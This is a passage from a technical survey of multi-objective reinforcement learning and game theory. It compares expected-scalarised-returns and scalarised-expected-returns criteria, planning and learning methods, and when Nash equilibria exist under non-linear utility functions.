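| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 3% | 17 hours |

The sizes are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions when its intermediate sets grew too large. Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set for ESR, which drops any policy that a random mixture of others dominates. In the largest problems, it still contained 53% of the policies, or more than 300. It makes sense to find out which criterion applies before computing sets this large, since a user who judges by averages needs only the Pareto front.

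### What each criterion can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal, including ESR and SER. It treats a goal as a ranking of policies. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can.

Under ESR, vector rewards can express nothing that a single reward can't, provided that the utility function can be anything. The designer can choose rewards and a discount factor that give every possible history a different total, and a function of that total can then assign any utility to any history. But such a function may assign very different utilities to totals that are almost equal. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that relying on arbitrary functions may limit the result's practical significance.

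Extra rewards do help under SER. Suppose we define one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which equals 1 whenever that combination occurs. The expected payoff vector then records how often a policy makes each transition, with later ones discounted. If policies have no memory, these frequencies determine the probability of every history, so a function of them can reproduce any ranking that is possible under ESR. This requires many objectives. The toxicity problem has six possible assignments of workers to tasks and six actions, so it would need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 rewards instead of three.

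SER can also express some goals that ESR can't. Suppose a commuter wants to be on time with probability at least ½ and doesn't care how far above ½ it is. Under SER, her utility is 1 if her average punctuality is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Under ESR, any function that gives a punctual trip more utility than a late one also ranks 90% punctuality above 60%. Her preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so whether being able to express them is an advantage depends on whether rationality requires those axioms.

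SER cannot always replace ESR if the objectives stay the same. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) has the same average as a guaranteed (0.5, 0.5), so SER gives them the same utility even when ESR does not.

The result also depends on the restriction to policies without memory. Rodriguez-Soto describes its extension to other policies as an open conjecture, but the coin example shows that the extension fails if rewards depend only on the latest step. Suppose a run has ten rounds. One policy tosses the coin once and uses the result in every round, while another tosses it again each round. Both choose A with probability ½ in every round, so they have the same expected payoffs for any such rewards, and therefore the same score under SER for any utility function. Under ESR, with the minimum applied to the average payoff, the first policy scores 0 and the second 3.77.

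### When a best policy exists

Some utility functions have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that, under SER, a continuous utility function always has a best policy for a given starting state if there are finitely many states and actions. The attainable expected vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches a maximum on such a set. The best policy may have to randomise, but it doesn't need memory.

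Even if utility is strictly increasing, there may be no optimal choice under SER. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above 0. Choosing the first option with probability p gives a utility of 2 − p/2 under SER, as long as p is positive. Utility therefore rises towards 2 as p approaches 0, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and utility falls to 1.

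Under ESR, this user prefers the first option, which is worth 1.5, to the second, which is worth 1. A best policy always exists under ESR if the problem has finitely many states and actions and ends after a fixed number of steps. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those that use memory, and randomising among them can't raise the average utility above that of the best one.

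An endless problem can still have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto describes an agent that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, with a discount factor of 0.1. Utility is the sum of the two discounted totals if both are positive and is negative otherwise, so the agent has to take (1, 0) at least once. Taking it only at the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only at the second 1,011.2, and only at the third 1,101.1. Waiting one more step is always better, but never taking it gives a negative utility.

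Rodriguez-Soto also extends the existence theorem for continuous utility to ESR, but the extension relies on an unproved assumption about the totals that memoryless policies can reach. The proof also compares only memoryless policies, which may not include the best policy. For example, with the options A, B and C and two rounds, the best memoryless policy is to choose B every time, which gives a utility of 4, while alternating between A and C gives 5.

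Even when every starting state has a best policy, these policies may conflict. Suppose the first leg of a journey gives a commuter (1, 0), and at the interchange she chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Her utility is √(x² + 1) + y/20. From home, the possible totals are (3, 20), with utility 4.16, and (4, 1), with utility 4.17, so she plans to take the second option. At the interchange, the remaining payoffs have utilities 3.24 and 3.21, so she now prefers the first. She changes her mind because her second calculation leaves out the first leg. If she adds the (1, 0) she has already earned, she compares (3, 20) with (4, 1) again and keeps to her plan. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that under SER some policy is best from every state if utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum. Under ESR, their result guarantees this only if utility is itself a weighted sum, plus a constant.

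## What a non-linear utility function demands of a planner

A commuter who ignores the payoffs from her first leg may abandon a good plan at the interchange. Ordinary planning has the same weakness, because it works backwards from the last step and counts only the payoffs still to come. This does no harm with a single reward or a weighted sum, because the payoffs already received add the same amount to every option and so can't change which is best.

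With a non-linear utility function, past payoffs can change the choice. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example where utility is the product of two totals. An agent has earned (0, 10) so far and can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) in the time left. Judged by future payoffs alone, the first option is worth 1 and the second 0. But the complete totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with utilities 11 and 100, so the agent should take the second. If **c** is the vector of payoffs so far and **G** the vector still to come, then in general

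max E[u(**c** + **G**)] ≠ u(**c**) + max E[u(**G**)],

where the maximum is over policies for the remaining steps.

### Why an agent may have to remember its payoffs

Vamplew and Foale show that under ESR an agent can do worse if it doesn't remember earlier payoffs. In their example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses one of the same two vectors. Utility is the minimum of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first payoff chooses the other vector and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell which vector it needs. Whether or not it randomises, it repeats the first payoff half the time and gets a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

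The usual remedy is to augment the state with the payoffs accumulated so far. Without this, the loss in utility can grow with the number of objectives. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with n objectives in which utility is the Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the payoffs. A policy that depends only on the current state has an expected utility of at most 1/n, while one that also depends on the accumulated payoffs can reach 1.

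An agent doesn't need memory if it has always collected the same payoffs by the time it reaches a given state, for instance because all rewards come on the last step. Vamplew and Foale also list fully deterministic environments, but there the agent can do without memory only if it never returns to a state. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that has three time slots left and starts in neighbourhood A. A ride in A pays (1, 0), a ride in B pays (0, 1), and driving from A to B takes a slot and pays nothing. To earn (1, 1), the taxi must take a passenger in A in the first slot and leave A in the second, so it has to act differently in the same place even though nothing is random. Knowing the time slot would be enough here, because the best plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

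### Rewards after training has ended

A conventional agent with a fixed policy no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still does, because it has to keep its record of payoffs up to date. Supplying rewards after training is easy in a video game but harder for robots that fold clothes or handle fluids, because engineers may measure their rewards with thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that are available only during training.

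A learned model can predict the missing rewards, but it predicts averages. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, a payoff that never occurs. The agent would again choose wrongly half the time and average 2.

Vamplew and Foale then add another route, which always gives a total of (3, 3) and so a utility of 3. An agent that observes its rewards should ignore this route because it can get a utility of 4, but an agent that won't observe them should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend building the reward model first and training the policy on its predictions, so that the agent learns to prefer the safer route. In this example, observing the rewards raises utility by 1 per run, so sensors would be worth at most that much. If every transition always gives the same reward vector, an accurate model's predictions equal the real rewards, and the agent loses no utility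 by not observing them.

### An exact method for ESR

With an augmented state, planning backwards works again. Let **c** be the discounted payoffs so far, t the number of steps left and H the total number of steps. The planner first assigns the utility of the final total to each possible end point, then works back:

V(s, **c**, 0) = u(**c**)

V(s, **c**, t) = maxₐ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, **c** + γ^(H−t) **R**(s, a, s′), t − 1).

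In the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), an agent that has (4, 0) and one step left can reach (8, 0), worth 0, or (4, 4), worth 4, so the value of that augmented state is 4. The same is true for (0, 4), so the value at the start is also 4. Choosing the best action in each augmented state is enough, and the agent never needs to randomise.

Learning programs often do better with feedback at every step than with one reward at the end. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) reward the agent with u(**c** + **r**) − u(**c**) for a step that adds **r** to the total so far, **c**. These rewards add up to the utility of the final total minus the constant u(**0**), so the best policy doesn't change. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea for utility functions that give extra weight to the worst-off objective.

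Keeping a record of past payoffs makes the planning problem much larger. Suppose a run has 20 undiscounted steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 in each objective. Each objective then has 21 possible totals, so the planner may have to consider every original state with 441 different payoff records if there are two objectives and with 4,084,101 if there are five. Discounting increases these numbers, because the same rewards in a different order give a different total.

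Peng and colleagues reduce the number of distinct totals by rounding each one to a grid with spacing α. They prove that the resulting policy is approximately optimal if the utility function is smooth, meaning that a small enough change in payoffs always causes only a small change in utility. For a fixed number of objectives, the computing time is pseudopolynomial. It grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, but also depends on numerical quantities such as the precision of the grid. They describe this as the first such guarantee for ESR, and report that the method significantly outperformed other approaches in experiments.

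Finer rounding makes the planner more precise but requires more computation. Suppose the planner rounds each objective's running total down to a multiple of α = 0.05 after each of 20 steps. Each total ends up at most 1 too low, so a user whose utility is the minimum of the totals loses at most 1. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 per step, the grid has 401 levels for each objective, which makes 160,801 points for two objectives and about 64 million for three. The guarantee doesn't cover utility functions that jump, such as one that is 1 if the commuter arrives on time and 0 otherwise, because a tiny rounding error could switch the utility between 0 and 1.

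### An exact method for SER

Under SER, the value of an extra point of comfort depends on the policy's average comfort over all runs, including runs that never reach the current state. A planner therefore can't find the best action by looking at one state at a time. It can instead choose how often to take each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, and let **r**(s, a) be the average reward vector for doing so. The planner maximises

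u( Σ_s,a x(s, a) **r**(s, a) )

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_s,a x(s, a) T(s, a, s′).

The last condition requires the agent to act in a state exactly as often as it starts there or arrives there. All the conditions are linear, so the permitted frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat sides. If u is concave, the function to be maximised is concave in x, so any local maximum a standard optimiser finds is also a global maximum. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

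With 100 states and five actions, this problem has only 500 unknowns, however many objectives there are. But the planner has to know the transition probabilities, and the user has to accept randomising. In an example from Kim and colleagues, utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product of the totals. Three actions lead to products of 9, 16 and 9. Under ESR, the second action is best. Under SER, choosing the first and third with equal probability is better, because the product of the average payoffs is then 25.

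*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies learning problems of this kind. Its setting includes the weighted sum as a special case, which reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Mertens and colleagues state that non-linear utility requires augmented states under SER as well as ESR. For SER, this is true when policies must be deterministic. In the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), always choosing (4, 0) at the second step gives an average total of (6, 2), with a minimum of 2. Remembering the first payoff changes the average to (4, 4), which raises the minimum to 4, but so does tossing a coin at the second step, which requires no memory.

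If the utility function u isn't concave, the optimiser may stop at a local maximum. When u is increasing and quasiconvex, mixing policies can't give higher utility than the best policy in the mix, so some policy in a convex coverage set is optimal. The planner can then avoid local maxima by computing that set, for example with Optimistic Linear Support, and picking the policy with the highest utility.

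Kim and colleagues also combine the two methods for goals that apply one function to each run and another to the averages. They tested their program on a simulated taxi with two groups of passengers, using only recorded data. The ESR policy consistently served both groups within a run. The SER policy served one group in some runs and the other group in the rest, so it was fair only on average. To learn from recordings, the program needs data that cover the relevant payoff records as well as the states and actions.

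### Learning by trial and error

When nobody can supply the transition probabilities, a program has to learn from experience or simulation. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare several such programs under ESR. One of them, expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), works as follows:

1. Run the current policy to the end and record every action and payoff.
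2. At each step t, add the payoffs received before it, **R**ₜ⁻, to those received from then on, **R**ₜ⁺, and apply u to the sum.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss −Σₜ u(**R**ₜ⁻ + **R**ₜ⁺) log π(aₜ | sₜ, **R**ₜ⁻, t). The higher a run's utility, the more strongly this favours the actions taken in it.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

Without discounting, the sum in step 2 is the same throughout a run. Every action therefore gets the same credit, even if it contributed nothing, so identifying which actions matter takes many runs.

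Hayes and colleagues' own method, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), simulates possible futures before each real action:

1. Starting from the current situation, the program moves through a tree of futures it has already simulated. It keeps many rough estimates of the expected utility of each action, typically 100. It draws one estimate at random for each action and follows the action with the highest.
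2. When it reaches a situation with untried actions, it tries one and finishes the run with random actions.
3. It adds the simulated payoffs to those the agent has really received, and applies u to the total.
4. It goes back along the path and uses the result to update each estimate with probability ½. Estimates for rarely tried actions vary more, which encourages the program to explore them.
5. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility, and the process starts again.

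A simpler version, NLU-MCTS, keeps one average for each action and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

One test was Fishwood, where an agent spends each of 13 steps either at a river, where it has a 25% chance of catching a fish, or in the woods, where it has a 65% chance of finding a piece of wood. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, and utility is the number of cooked fish. If the agent has two pieces of wood and no fish with five steps left, it should go to the river, where it has a 76% chance of catching at least one fish in five tries. Averaged over ten experiments, DMCTS had the highest utility, followed by NLU-MCTS and EUPG. C51, a standard single-objective program, learned nothing useful because it applied the utility function to each step separately, and no single step produces a cooked fish.

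The other test was a power-supply problem whose three objectives were cost, emissions and penalties for exceeding the generators' limits. DMCTS reached an average utility of −1.54 × 10²¹, compared with −1.75 × 10²¹ for EUPG and −1.80 × 10²¹ for NLU-MCTS. So tree search didn't always end with a better result than EUPG, although it learned faster. Both tree searches also need a simulator they can run from any situation.

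Actor-critic programs learn a policy together with estimates of its payoffs. For SER, Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, learn a separate estimate for each objective and use the chain rule to improve the policy:

∇u(**V**) = Σᵢ (∂u/∂Vᵢ) ∇Vᵢ.

Each update thus follows a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current averages. If utility is the product and the averages are (6, 2), the weights are 2 and 6, so the program gives more weight to the objective with the lower average. For ESR, Peng, Pauwels and Baier warn in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* that applying single-objective methods often introduces bias. Their program has a critic that estimates utility.

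### Local choices in a random environment

Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the future payoffs of each action in each state, then choose the action that looks best. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested whether such methods find the best deterministic policy under SER. In their Space Traders problem, an agent flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, take a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or teleport, which takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The user wants the shortest average time with an overall success rate of at least 88%.

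Flying out directly and back indirectly is the best of the nine deterministic policies, with a success rate of 90% and an average time of 14.5. Standard Q-learning found this policy in only one of 20 runs. At planet B, the agent doesn't account for flights that failed before reaching B, so it prefers the direct route back, which meets the target with a 90% success rate and is faster than the indirect one. It must then fly out indirectly to meet the target over the whole trip, which gives an average time of 19.9.

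Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. They also repeated the tests with a learning rate that fell to zero, so later results changed the estimates less and less. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 | 0 | Ignores runs that never reach the current state |
| Reward of −1 for a failed flight | 10 | 20 | Found the best policy in 0 of 20 runs after an extra stop was added |
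| Statistics about other runs | 15 | 20 | Found the best policy in 0 of 20 runs when the two legs' time costs were swapped |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states |

The last method makes no local choices, so its six failures with a constant learning rate must come from errors in the estimates. A small error can make a policy seem to meet the 88% target when it doesn't. In one run, a lucky streak made flying directly both ways look best, although its true success rate is 81%. Lowering the learning rate over time fixes this problem, but it only makes standard Q-learning settle more reliably on the wrong policy.

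If the agent may randomise, planning with frequencies finds a better policy than any of the nine deterministic ones. On the way out, the agent teleports with probability 0.8 and takes the indirect route with probability 0.2, and it always returns indirectly. Its success rate is exactly 88% and its average time is 11.2. Some of the difficulty in Space Traders therefore comes from requiring a deterministic policy, though Ding and colleagues note that some applications need one.

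### When a weighted sum is good enough

If a weighted sum plus a constant always stays within ε of the true utility over the attainable totals, then planning with the weighted sum loses at most 2ε. For example, suppose utility is the product xy of two totals that always lie between 9 and 11. The function 10x + 10y − 100 differs from xy by at most 1, so the loss is at most 2 out of about 100, which hardly justifies solving a larger planning problem. If the totals can be anywhere between 0 and 20, the same function can be off by 100, and the guarantee is useless.

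Weighted sums fail badly in Fishwood. Unless the two places tie, the same place scores higher at every step, so the agent ends up with plenty of fish or plenty of wood but hardly any cooked fish.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues gave mixed results for a simulated walking robot whose two objectives were movement in two perpendicular directions. When utility rewarded specialising in one direction within each run, a weighted sum with all the weight on one objective scored 1,222, compared with 689 for equal weights, so choosing better weights was very effective. When the goal also required balance between the directions across runs, the best of the three weighted sums scored 13.05 and Kim and colleagues' program scored 13.69. That score is a sum of logarithms, so the product of the two average utilities was almost twice as high with the program.

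When the utility function is concave, a designer can check how much an ESR planner could gain before building it. The highest possible SER score is an upper limit on the ESR score, and the frequency method can compute it without an augmented state. If a policy from a weighted sum already has an ESR score close to this limit, better planning can't add much. In the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), the limit is 4 and a weighted sum earns 2. A planner that remembers payoffs reaches the limit. But the limit isn't always reachable. In the earlier choice between (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), made once and judged by the minimum, the limit is 5 but the best ESR score is 4.

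The extra computation that ESR planning requires is easiest to justify when there are two or three objectives, runs are short and the agent can still observe its payoffs after deployment. Under SER, planning with the true utility takes little more computation than planning with a weighted sum if the transition probabilities are known, the utility function is concave and the user accepts randomising.

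## Games with known utility functions: when a Nash equilibrium exists

Unlike a planner acting alone, a player in a game can't work out the payoffs of each policy without knowing what the other players will do. Game theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one if players can randomize and each player's payoff is a single number. When payoffs are vectors and the utility functions are known, existence can depend on whether players apply their functions before or after averaging the payoffs over random outcomes.

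David Blackwell introduced games with vector payoffs in 1956, but for decades most analyses used only linear utility functions. With a linear function, averaging the payoffs before or after applying it gives the same result, so few authors had reason to specify the order. Felten and colleagues note that most later work has assumed known utility functions and one-shot games.

### Equilibrium under ESR and under SER

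A multi-objective normal-form game has n players, each with finitely many actions, and gives player i the payoff vector **p**ᵢ(a) when the players choose the combination of actions a. If each player i plays action aᵢ with probability sᵢ(aᵢ), independently of the others, the combination a occurs with probability s(a) = s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ). Player i's score is then

ESR: Σₐ s(a) uᵢ(**p**ᵢ(a))

SER: uᵢ( Σₐ s(a) **p**ᵢ(a) ).

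A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium under one of these criteria if no player can raise their score on that criterion by changing only their own strategy.

The ESR score depends only on the numbers uᵢ(**p**ᵢ(a)), which are the payoffs in the trade-off game. The ESR equilibria are therefore exactly the equilibria of the trade-off game, and at least one exists by Nash's theorem. *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves this for utility functions of any form. The functions can even be discontinuous, because the trade-off game uses their values at only finitely many points.

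This argument fails under SER. In an ordinary game, the score of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the scores of its actions, so any mix of two equally good actions is just as good as either one. Under SER, such a mix can be better or worse than both.

### A game without an equilibrium

Röpke and colleagues (2022) give a small game with no SER equilibrium. X chooses the row and Y the column, and X's vector comes first in each cell.

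| | Y: A | Y: B |
|---|---|---|
| **X: A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **X: B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

Both players' utility is the sum of squares, x² + y², which produces this trade-off game:

| | Y: A | Y: B |
|---|---|---|
| **X: A** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **X: B** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

This is a form of matching pennies, in which X wants to choose the same action as Y, and Y wants to choose a different one. In the only equilibrium, both play A with probability ½, and each gets an expected utility of 2.5.

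Under SER there is no equilibrium, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose Y plays A with probability q. X's average payoff is (1 + q, 0) from action A and (0, 2 − q) from action B. These vectors are different for every q.
2. The sum of squares is strictly convex, so a blend of two different vectors is worth less than the better of them. X therefore always does best with a single action and never with a mix.
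3. The same is true of Y. If X plays A with probability p, Y's averages are (2 − p, 0) from A and (0, 1 + p) from B, which also always differ.
4. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to choose a single action. But in every cell, one player has a utility of 1 and can get 4 by switching. From (A, A), Y switches to B, then X switches to B, Y goes back to A, and X goes back to A.

The fifty-fifty mix is no longer stable because X would get a higher utility by always playing A. The mix gives X an average of (0.75, 0.75), with a utility of 1.125, while always playing A would give X (1.5, 0), with a utility of 2.25.

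Lin and colleagues use the same game with all payoffs halved to show that requiring players to prefer more of every objective doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. The sum of squares is already strictly increasing, as well as continuous, for non-negative payoffs.

In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues published the first result showing that a Nash equilibrium need not exist in this setting. In their game, two players, X and Y, each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same vector. It is (4, 0) if both choose left, and each step to the right by either player moves one point from the first objective to the second, down to (0, 4) if both choose right. X's utility is the sum of squares and Y's is the product, so X wants an unequal average and Y an equal one. Whatever X does, Y can bring the average to (2, 2), which maximises the product. But X can then raise the sum of squares from 8 to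 at least 10 by always choosing left or always choosing right. At least one player can therefore always gain by changing strategy, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Under ESR, the game has an equilibrium in which Y chooses middle and X tosses a coin between left and right, with utilities of 10 for X and 3 for Y.

### Utility functions that guarantee an equilibrium

Röpke and colleagues proved that an SER equilibrium exists if every player has a continuous quasiconcave utility function. Their proof converts the game into one with infinitely many actions:

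1. Treat each mixed strategy as a single action in a new game. If a player has two actions, the new game has one action for every probability between 0 and 1. Its payoff is the player's SER score, which is a single number.
2. Each player's set of strategies in the new game is closed, bounded and convex, and the payoffs change continuously with the strategies.
3. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, blending two of player i's strategies blends their average payoff vectors in the same proportion. Because uᵢ is quasiconcave, the blended strategy scores at least as much as the worse of the two.
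4. A standard theorem says that a game with these properties has an equilibrium in which every player picks a single strategy.
5. Each of those strategies is a mixed strategy in the original game, so the original game has an equilibrium too.

The theorem in step 4 holds because any mix of two best responses is also a best response, so the best responses form a set without gaps, as the fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem requires. In the game without an equilibrium, X's best response jumps from always playing B to always playing A as Y's probability of playing A rises past ½. This gap includes the even mix, X's only strategy that makes Y indifferent between A and B.

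If both players in that game have the product as their utility function instead, an equilibrium exists. X's score is then

p(1 − p)(1 + q)(2 − q),

which is highest at p = ½ whatever Y does. Y's best choice is likewise q = ½. Both get an average of (0.75, 0.75), with a utility of 0.5625. Under ESR, every cell of the table has a product of 0, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium and all of them are worth nothing.

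The theorem also covers the two commuters choosing between taxi and train, if each wants to minimize the larger of their own average cost and average travel time. When Y takes the train, X's best response is to take the taxi with probability 5/7, which brings both averages to about 15.7. Always taking the taxi would cost X 20, and always taking the train would take 30 units of time. When Y takes the taxi, X's best response is to share it, which costs 10 and takes 10 units of time. The only SER equilibrium is for both to take the taxi.

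To guarantee a Nash equilibrium, every player's utility function only has to be continuous and quasiconcave over the average payoffs that the game can produce. The product of the payoffs is quasiconcave if they are never negative, but this can fail if their signs vary. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a product of 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has a product of 0. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the utility with a bonus for any positive amount of x is quasiconcave for non-negative payoffs, but its jump leaves the player without a best response, so there can be no equilibrium. Players who need a minimum level of some objective often have functions with jumps like this. In Rădulescu and colleagues' game, the guarantee doesn't apply because X's utility is not quasiconcave, although Y's is.

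These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many games with other utility functions also have SER equilibria. The theorem covers the product, the minimum and most other functions that represent a preference for balance, but it doesn't cover players who prefer extremes.

### The correspondence with continuous games

In a continuous game, each player chooses from a closed and bounded set of strategies, and payoffs vary continuously with their choices. Economists use such games to model firms that can set any price within a range. The proof above turns a multi-objective game into a continuous one. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) shows that the conversion also works in reverse if the strategy sets are convex.

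The reverse direction uses an "identity game", in which the payoff vector records what everybody did. With two players and two actions each, both players receive these vectors:

| | Y: A | Y: B |
|---|---|---|
| **X: A** | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| **X: B** | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

If X plays A with probability ½ and Y plays A with probability ⅓, the average payoff vector is (½, ½, ⅓, ⅔), which lists both mixed strategies. A utility function can therefore convert this vector into the corresponding strategies of the continuous game and return their payoff in that game.

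In one continuous game, two players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1. The first player receives 2xy² − x² − y and the second loses the same amount. For a given y, the first player's best choice is x = y². For a given positive x, the second player's best choice is y = 1/(4x), capped at 1. Solving the two equations gives y³ = ¼, so the equilibrium is x ≈ 0.397 and y ≈ 0.630. In the multi-objective version, each player has only the actions −1 and 1, and the probability-weighted average of these actions replaces the chosen number. At equilibrium, the players choose 1 with probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.81.

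Pure-strategy equilibria of the continuous game correspond exactly to mixed-strategy equilibria under SER. This explains why an SER equilibrium may not exist, since a continuous game, as has long been known, may have no pure-strategy equilibrium. The correspondence also means that methods for one type of game can help with the other, although converting from a continuous game may be computationally hard.

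The conversion can mislead if the strategy sets don't meet its conditions. Röpke and colleagues tried it on a model of two competing firms that can set any positive price. In each of the model's two equilibria, one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. The set of positive prices is neither closed nor bounded, so the researchers had to limit it. With prices from 1 to 30, their learning program found both equilibria. With prices from 4 to 30, it settled on 22.99 for both firms. That is an equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original, where either firm could earn more by charging about 2.

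#### Randomising over mixed strategies

Continuous games always have an equilibrium if players may randomise over their strategies. In a multi-objective game, this means choosing a mixed strategy at random and then keeping to it. Röpke and colleagues call this a hierarchical strategy, whose score is the average of the SER scores of the mixed strategies it may select. They prove that every multi-objective normal-form game with continuous utility functions has an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies.

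The game without an SER equilibrium has a simple equilibrium if players can randomize once, before a long series of rounds. Each player tosses a coin to decide between "always A" and "always B", which gives each an expected utility of 2.5. If X instead played A with probability p in every round, X's expected utility would be 2.5(p² + (1 − p)²), which is never more than 2.5. The calculation for Y is the same.

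This solution suits players who must commit for a whole period, such as bidders who give an automated auctioneer a strategy for many rounds. But it changes what the players maximise. They average payoffs within the period, apply the utility function, and then average the utilities over the initial coin tosses. The result doesn't help players who care about the average over all periods, or who can react once they notice that their opponent always plays A.

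### Different equilibria under each criterion

Even if equilibria exist under both criteria, they can be completely different. Röpke and colleagues show this with a game in which both players always receive the same payoff vector.

| | Y: A | Y: B |
|---|---|---|
| **X: A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **X: B** | (0, 1) | (−10, 0) |

Both have the utility function

u(x, y) = 0.1x + max(0, x) · max(0, y).

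In the trade-off game, (A, A) is worth 0.1, the cells with one A and one B are worth 0, and (B, B) is worth −1. A is better than B whatever the other player does, so (A, A) is the only ESR equilibrium.

Under SER, a player whose opponent always chooses A can do better by mixing. Playing A with probability x gives an average of (x, 1 − x), with a utility of

0.1x + x(1 − x) = 1.1x − x².

The maximum is at x = 11/20, so if Y always plays A, X should play A with probability 11/20 and B with probability 9/20. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which gives both players a utility of 0.3025. Y has no reason to change, because any chance of both playing B risks the payoff of −10. The game has a second SER equilibrium with the roles reversed.

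In a third, symmetric SER equilibrium, both players choose A about 90% of the time. Because neither can rely on the other to choose A, they sometimes end up at (B, B), so each gets a utility of only about 0.2. All three equilibria are better than (A, A) for players who judge by averages. An analyst who solved the trade-off game for such players would predict an outcome they would leave and miss the stable ones.

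### Equilibria without randomising

ESR and SER are closer when players choose single actions. If the payoffs in each cell are certain, there is nothing to average, so a combination of single actions has the same utility under both criteria.

Every pure SER equilibrium, in which each player uses a single action, is also an ESR equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain under SER by switching to another single action. Utilities are the same under both criteria when every player uses a single action, so no such switch helps under ESR either. Switching to a mixed strategy doesn't help, because its ESR score is a weighted average of the scores of its actions.

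The converse can fail, as it does for (A, A) in the previous game, because under SER a mixed strategy may be better than every action in it. This can't happen if every player's utility function is quasiconvex, since a weighted average of vectors is then never better than the best of them. Röpke and colleagues conclude that in this case the pure equilibria are the same under both criteria. The utility functions don't have to be continuous.

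Another game from Rădulescu and colleagues shows why the shape of the utility function matters. Both players receive the vector in the table. X's utility is again the sum of squares, and Y's is the product.

| | Y: left | Y: middle | Y: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X: left** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **X: middle** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **X: right** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Under ESR the game has three pure equilibria, in which both players choose left, both choose middle or both choose right. Rădulescu and colleagues list all three as SER equilibria too. But Y's product utility isn't quasiconvex, so Y may gain by mixing. If X chooses left, Y can raise its utility from 4 to 4.08 by choosing left with probability 5/6 and middle with probability 1/6, for an average payoff of about (3.5, 1.17). If X chooses right, Y can raise its utility from 3 to 3.125 by choosing middle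 a quarter of the time. Only the equilibrium where both choose middle remains under SER, because its payoff of (3, 2) dominates Y's alternatives there.

#### Finding the pure equilibria

The result for quasiconvex utility leads to a simple algorithm:

1. Apply each player's utility function to every payoff vector, which gives the trade-off game.
2. Go through all combinations of single actions.
3. Keep each combination in which no player gains by switching to another action.

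With five players and four actions each, there are 1,024 combinations of actions and 15 ways for a single player to switch from each, so the search needs at most 15,360 comparisons. Adding objectives lengthens only the first step. If some utility functions aren't quasiconvex, the algorithm still finds every pure SER equilibrium, but it may also return combinations that aren't equilibria. The analyst then has to check whether any player could gain by randomizing over actions.

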